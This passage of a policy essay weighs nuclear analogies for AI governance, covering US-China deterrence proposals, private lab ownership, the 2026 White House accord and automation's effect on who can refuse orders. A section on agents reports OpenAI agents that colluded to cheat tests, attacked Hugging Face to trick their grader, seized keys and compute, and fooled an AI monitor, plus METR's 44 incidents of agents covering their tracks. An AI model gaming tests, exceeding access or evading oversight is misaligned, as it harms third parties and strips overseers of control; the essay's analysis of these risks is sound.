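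Their best argument is that restraint may not have to be fully convincing. A rival has reason to attack only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States is about to get it, and the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Suppose that the rival puts these chances at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, each assuming the ones before it. The danger it sees is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

If the rival would attack whenever the danger exceeded 0.1, measures that cut the last figure from 0.4 to 0.2 would halve the danger from 0.12 to 0.06 and prevent an attack. If the rival were certain of the first two, the same measures would only reduce the danger from 0.4 to 0.2, and it would still attack. Demonstrated restraint therefore depends on rivals staying unsure about what AI can do. They may become more certain as the technology improves, which is when reassurance matters most.

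### Putting data centres within a rival's reach

In July 2026 a group led by Kokotajlo published a much more radical proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It describes a deal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. To deter each other from cheating, they accept "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running.

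Plan A depends first on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, reports an estimate that sales records and the size of data centres would reveal 98.5 per cent of them. If a country hid the other 1.5 per cent and its secret methods halved the compute needed for a given task each year, the hidden chips could do after about six years what all the chips could do at the start. If each halving took two years, this would take about twelve. The project expects a hidden programme to need more than a decade to become decisive, but in *Additional research for Plan A* its members say they disagreed about secret programmes and remain very uncertain.

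Forethought's main worry is that the plan lets countries keep adding chips while it holds back their software. The world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an improvement that would have taken a year with 2030's compute could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day. The other side would have to detect the cheating and destroy the data centres within that time.

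A country might also decide not to attack. In the Cold War, fear of retaliation gave each superpower a reason to hold back. The same fear would work against this plan, which depends on each country being willing to attack if the other cheats. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return. To prevent a quick recovery, each would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and much of its automated industry. A president facing those losses might prefer to join the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, adds that the plan explains the stalemate in detail but says almost nothing about how the two countries would make decisions together.

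Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy with no one like Stanislav Petrov to question it. Forethought also suggests limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. A country that cheated would then have less compute to exploit, and governments could add chips later if the arrangement worked, which would be much easier than persuading them to demolish existing data centres. The drawback is that better software, unlike a data centre, can leak to secret projects.

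## Companies and AI systems as holders of power

In all the historical precedents, governments commanded the weapons that made them powerful. Truman controlled the atomic bombs he offered to give up, and the governments that agreed to scrap battleships in 1922 owned them. But private companies build the leading AI models, and the models increasingly act without a person approving each step. A government may therefore be unable to keep a promise about AI, or to control AI even when its country leads in it. If it can control AI, it may need the consent of fewer people to exercise power than any past hegemon did.

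### What private ownership changes

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Gibbons compares a president who can launch nuclear weapons with an executive who can release a powerful model. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war, whereas the executive answers to investors. The armed forces also keep nuclear weapons under guard, while an AI company makes money by getting as many people as possible to use its models.

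A company that sells an AI system has to let customers use it, so foreign rivals can study and imitate it. But the company can keep what happens inside its laboratory secret from its own government. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues write in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026) that security policy will depend on better information from the laboratories, as nuclear strategy once depended on nuclear scientists. Most of those scientists worked for governments or their contractors, whereas today's AI researchers mostly work for companies that could lose business by reporting bad news.

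Competition also gives companies a reason to hurry. Daalder argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that the laboratories most worried about AI are also afraid of losing the market to less careful competitors, and that governments have the same fear about China. He proposes state ownership and suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic. But that would leave Anthropic's competitors free to continue, and state ownership of nuclear weapons did not prevent an arms race.

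Private ownership makes it harder for a government to offer restraint abroad. Suppose that Washington promises Beijing a pause, and that six American companies each have an independent 95 per cent chance of observing it for a year. The chance that all six do is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74 per cent

If penalties raised each company's chance to 99 per cent, the combined chance would be about 94 per cent. American courts could enforce a treaty backed by law, as Dodge and Hochberg assume, but a voluntary promise gives them little to enforce.

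### The East India Company

States have shared this much power with companies before. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The Company raised its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. The directors in London could not closely supervise any of this because sending a letter to India and getting a reply took about a year.

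Parliament was even slower to act. It first regulated the Company's rule in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan, and created a board to supervise it in 1784. The Crown took over the Company's territory only in 1858, after a major rebellion. Britain had meanwhile acquired an empire that its government had not planned, and had to take responsibility for wars that the Company's officers had started.

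The Company is a good precedent for a government that falls behind what a private firm is doing in its name, but a poor one for a firm that defies the state at home. The Company had soldiers and land thousands of miles from London, whereas American AI companies have their headquarters and much of their equipment within reach of American courts and police. If Washington falls behind, it is more likely because it doesn't know what the companies have built or doesn't want to slow them down.

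### What Washington did in 2026

The American government acted quickly on frontier AI in June. It first set up voluntary pre-release reviews of frontier models. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of its Mythos model, and the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that this forced Anthropic to disable both. Export controls are much weaker once a model has leaked. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) points out that they have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

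The law also limited what the government could do to Anthropic. According to War on the Rocks, the courts found that the government had acted unlawfully in designating the company a supply chain risk.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

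- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from breaking into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and its text allows that Congress might later turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

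Officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have board committees review their compliance by the same day. More than two months after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable, but its first deadline had not yet arrived.

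Much will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode, and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. The accord does not stop a company from setting similar terms for an auditor it chooses and pays.

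An earlier set of promises had mixed results. In July 2023 several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and others joined later. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review from a year later that found more progress on security testing than on public reporting of what models could do. It was unclear how much of this progress the companies would have made without the commitments. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said they would.

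Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, including a bill that would create a way to shut down dangerous models. A 2026 Foreign Affairs article, summarised in Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza". Bomba atomică nu este un model*, argues that the recent incidents probably won't sustain enough political pressure for lasting oversight, because they have done no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than building international frameworks. The two tasks are connected because Washington can't credibly offer China limits that it hasn't imposed on its own companies.

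### The price of giving up AI

A country that abandons a nuclear weapons programme usually saves money. The Foreign Affairs article on the nuclear analogy notes that Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost. South Korea and Taiwan gave theirs up under American pressure, in return for protection and access to markets, and South Africa dismantled the six warheads it had built. Hospitals and factories in these countries did not depend on nuclear weapons, and they could all keep civilian nuclear power.

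AI has uses in almost every industry, so giving it up would cost far more. As an invented example, suppose that an economy grows by 3 per cent a year with advanced AI and 2 per cent without it. After 20 years, the country that gave up AI would be about

1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.03)²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

poorer than it would otherwise have been. It would also have less to spend on defence. Pruet and colleagues observe that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, let merchant ships work out their longitude, and it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

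The leader in AI has the most to lose. Kahl estimates in Foreign Affairs that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. American companies plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy, and they need customers to pay for it.

These drawbacks apply much more to a general ban on AI than to a narrow one. Miotti wants governments to prohibit only superintelligence, which would leave existing products on sale. Such a ban would give up the extra benefit superintelligence might have brought and avoid the harm it might have done, and nobody can estimate either well. But companies improve their ordinary products through the same research that might lead to superintelligence, so a ban with any safety margin would also stop some useful work.

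### Agents that exceed their authority

Battleships and bombs needed people to operate them, and people sometimes used weapons without permission, as Soviet officers did when they shot down an American U-2 over Cuba in 1962. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can themselves exceed their authority, and hundreds of them can do so together.

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example. OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve, in a supposedly sealed environment. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the findings of outside researchers OpenAI had invited from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat on the tests. They shared out the work, and some accepted failure in their own tests to help the rest. They attacked Hugging Face as part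 of an effort to learn how to trick the automated system that marked their answers.

OpenAI had not authorised any of this, so the incident is strong evidence that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its agents. But the agents were trying to pass tests that people had set them, which does not amount to a bid for power. Showing one would require evidence that the agents aimed to keep control of computers or people for purposes beyond the tests.

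This is only partly reassuring. The agents also obtained secret keys and access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers, which would be useful for almost any purpose. An agent with a more ambitious task might take control of such resources without valuing power for its own sake. The evidence about motives is also incomplete, because the investigators relied on an AI model to read most of the records. They found that the model tended to believe the rogue agents' reasoning, and they could not be sure of catching it if it lied. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the episode felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." This is an informed impression, as nobody has a way to measure how close an episode comes to a takeover.

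The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions and sometimes tried to cover their tracks. METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst incidents and work out what motivated the agents. We can't calculate a failure rate from the 44 incidents without knowing how many tasks agents completed properly.

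Losing control of AI agents would undermine deterrence, because threats work on people who can decide to hold back. If China threatens to retaliate for a cyberattack, the American government has a reason not to order one, but an agent that nobody directs may attack regardless of the harm to the United States. China might also refuse to believe that an attack by American agents was unauthorised. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which rivals raise the risk of a disaster that neither wants. A government that does this in a crisis normally expects to be able to stop, but it might not be able to if it does not control its agents.

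### A leader that needs fewer people

Past leaders depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the political scientist Gene Sharp argued that rulers have power only while enough people obey them. In late October 1918, German sailors refused to sail for a last battle with the British. Their mutiny spread, and the Kaiser abdicated within two weeks. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, which collapsed after three days. Allies have refused too. In 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey.

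The argument that AI could remove this restraint has four premises:

1. A leading power has needed soldiers, officials, taxpayers and allies to carry out its policies.
2. Enough of them could refuse to stop some of the worst policies.
3. AI could do most of the work for which the leader needed them.
4. AI would obey whoever controlled it.

If all four are true, a government or company with the best AI could do things that no past hegemon's own people would have allowed.

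The first premise is broadly right, but how many people a leader needs depends on the task. A president already needs only a few officers to launch a nuclear attack. Governing a hostile country takes a great many people, which is why occupying Iraq was so much harder than invading it.

The second premise is only sometimes true. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956, and the East India Company conquered much of India with Indian soldiers. Refusal works best when many people refuse at once, and rulers try hard to prevent that.

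Machines would have to do a great deal of physical work for the third premise to be completely true, including repairing vehicles and guarding buildings. Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. But partial automation could matter a lot. Suppose that an illegal order succeeds only if every unit involved obeys, and that each has an independent 99 per cent chance of obeying. With 500 units, the chance of success is

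0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent

With 50 units, it is about 61 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a leader who needs fewer soldiers still has fewer people who could refuse. The same applies inside AI companies. Gibbons notes that employees are publicly resigning to draw attention to the dangers of AI, but their departures will matter less to their employers as AI does more of the research.

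Taxpayers could lose influence as well. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less to fear from a tax strike or a general strike. Some oil-rich monarchies already collect little tax and allow little opposition. Norway has remained democratic with a large oil income, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not do what their owner wanted. A ruler who replaced soldiers with such agents might find them pursuing some other goal. Developers could also train models to refuse unlawful orders, though whoever controls a model can usually retrain it. Better methods of controlling AI would make a rogue system less likely but also make an obedient machine army more feasible.

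Private ownership could help here. Anthropic checked the American government when it refused to give way over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though the Pentagon punished the company. If the state owned the company, as Daalder proposes, that check would disappear. A company could also abuse its position, so the safest owner may be one that needs others' cooperation to use its models for force.

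Even a leader with perfectly obedient AI would face some outside limits. The leader would depend on Taiwan's chip factories, which use machines from a single Dutch company. Those suppliers could refuse to sell more, though chips already installed would keep working. Nuclear-armed rivals could retaliate if the leader attacked them, but their weapons would do little to protect the leader's citizens from the leader.
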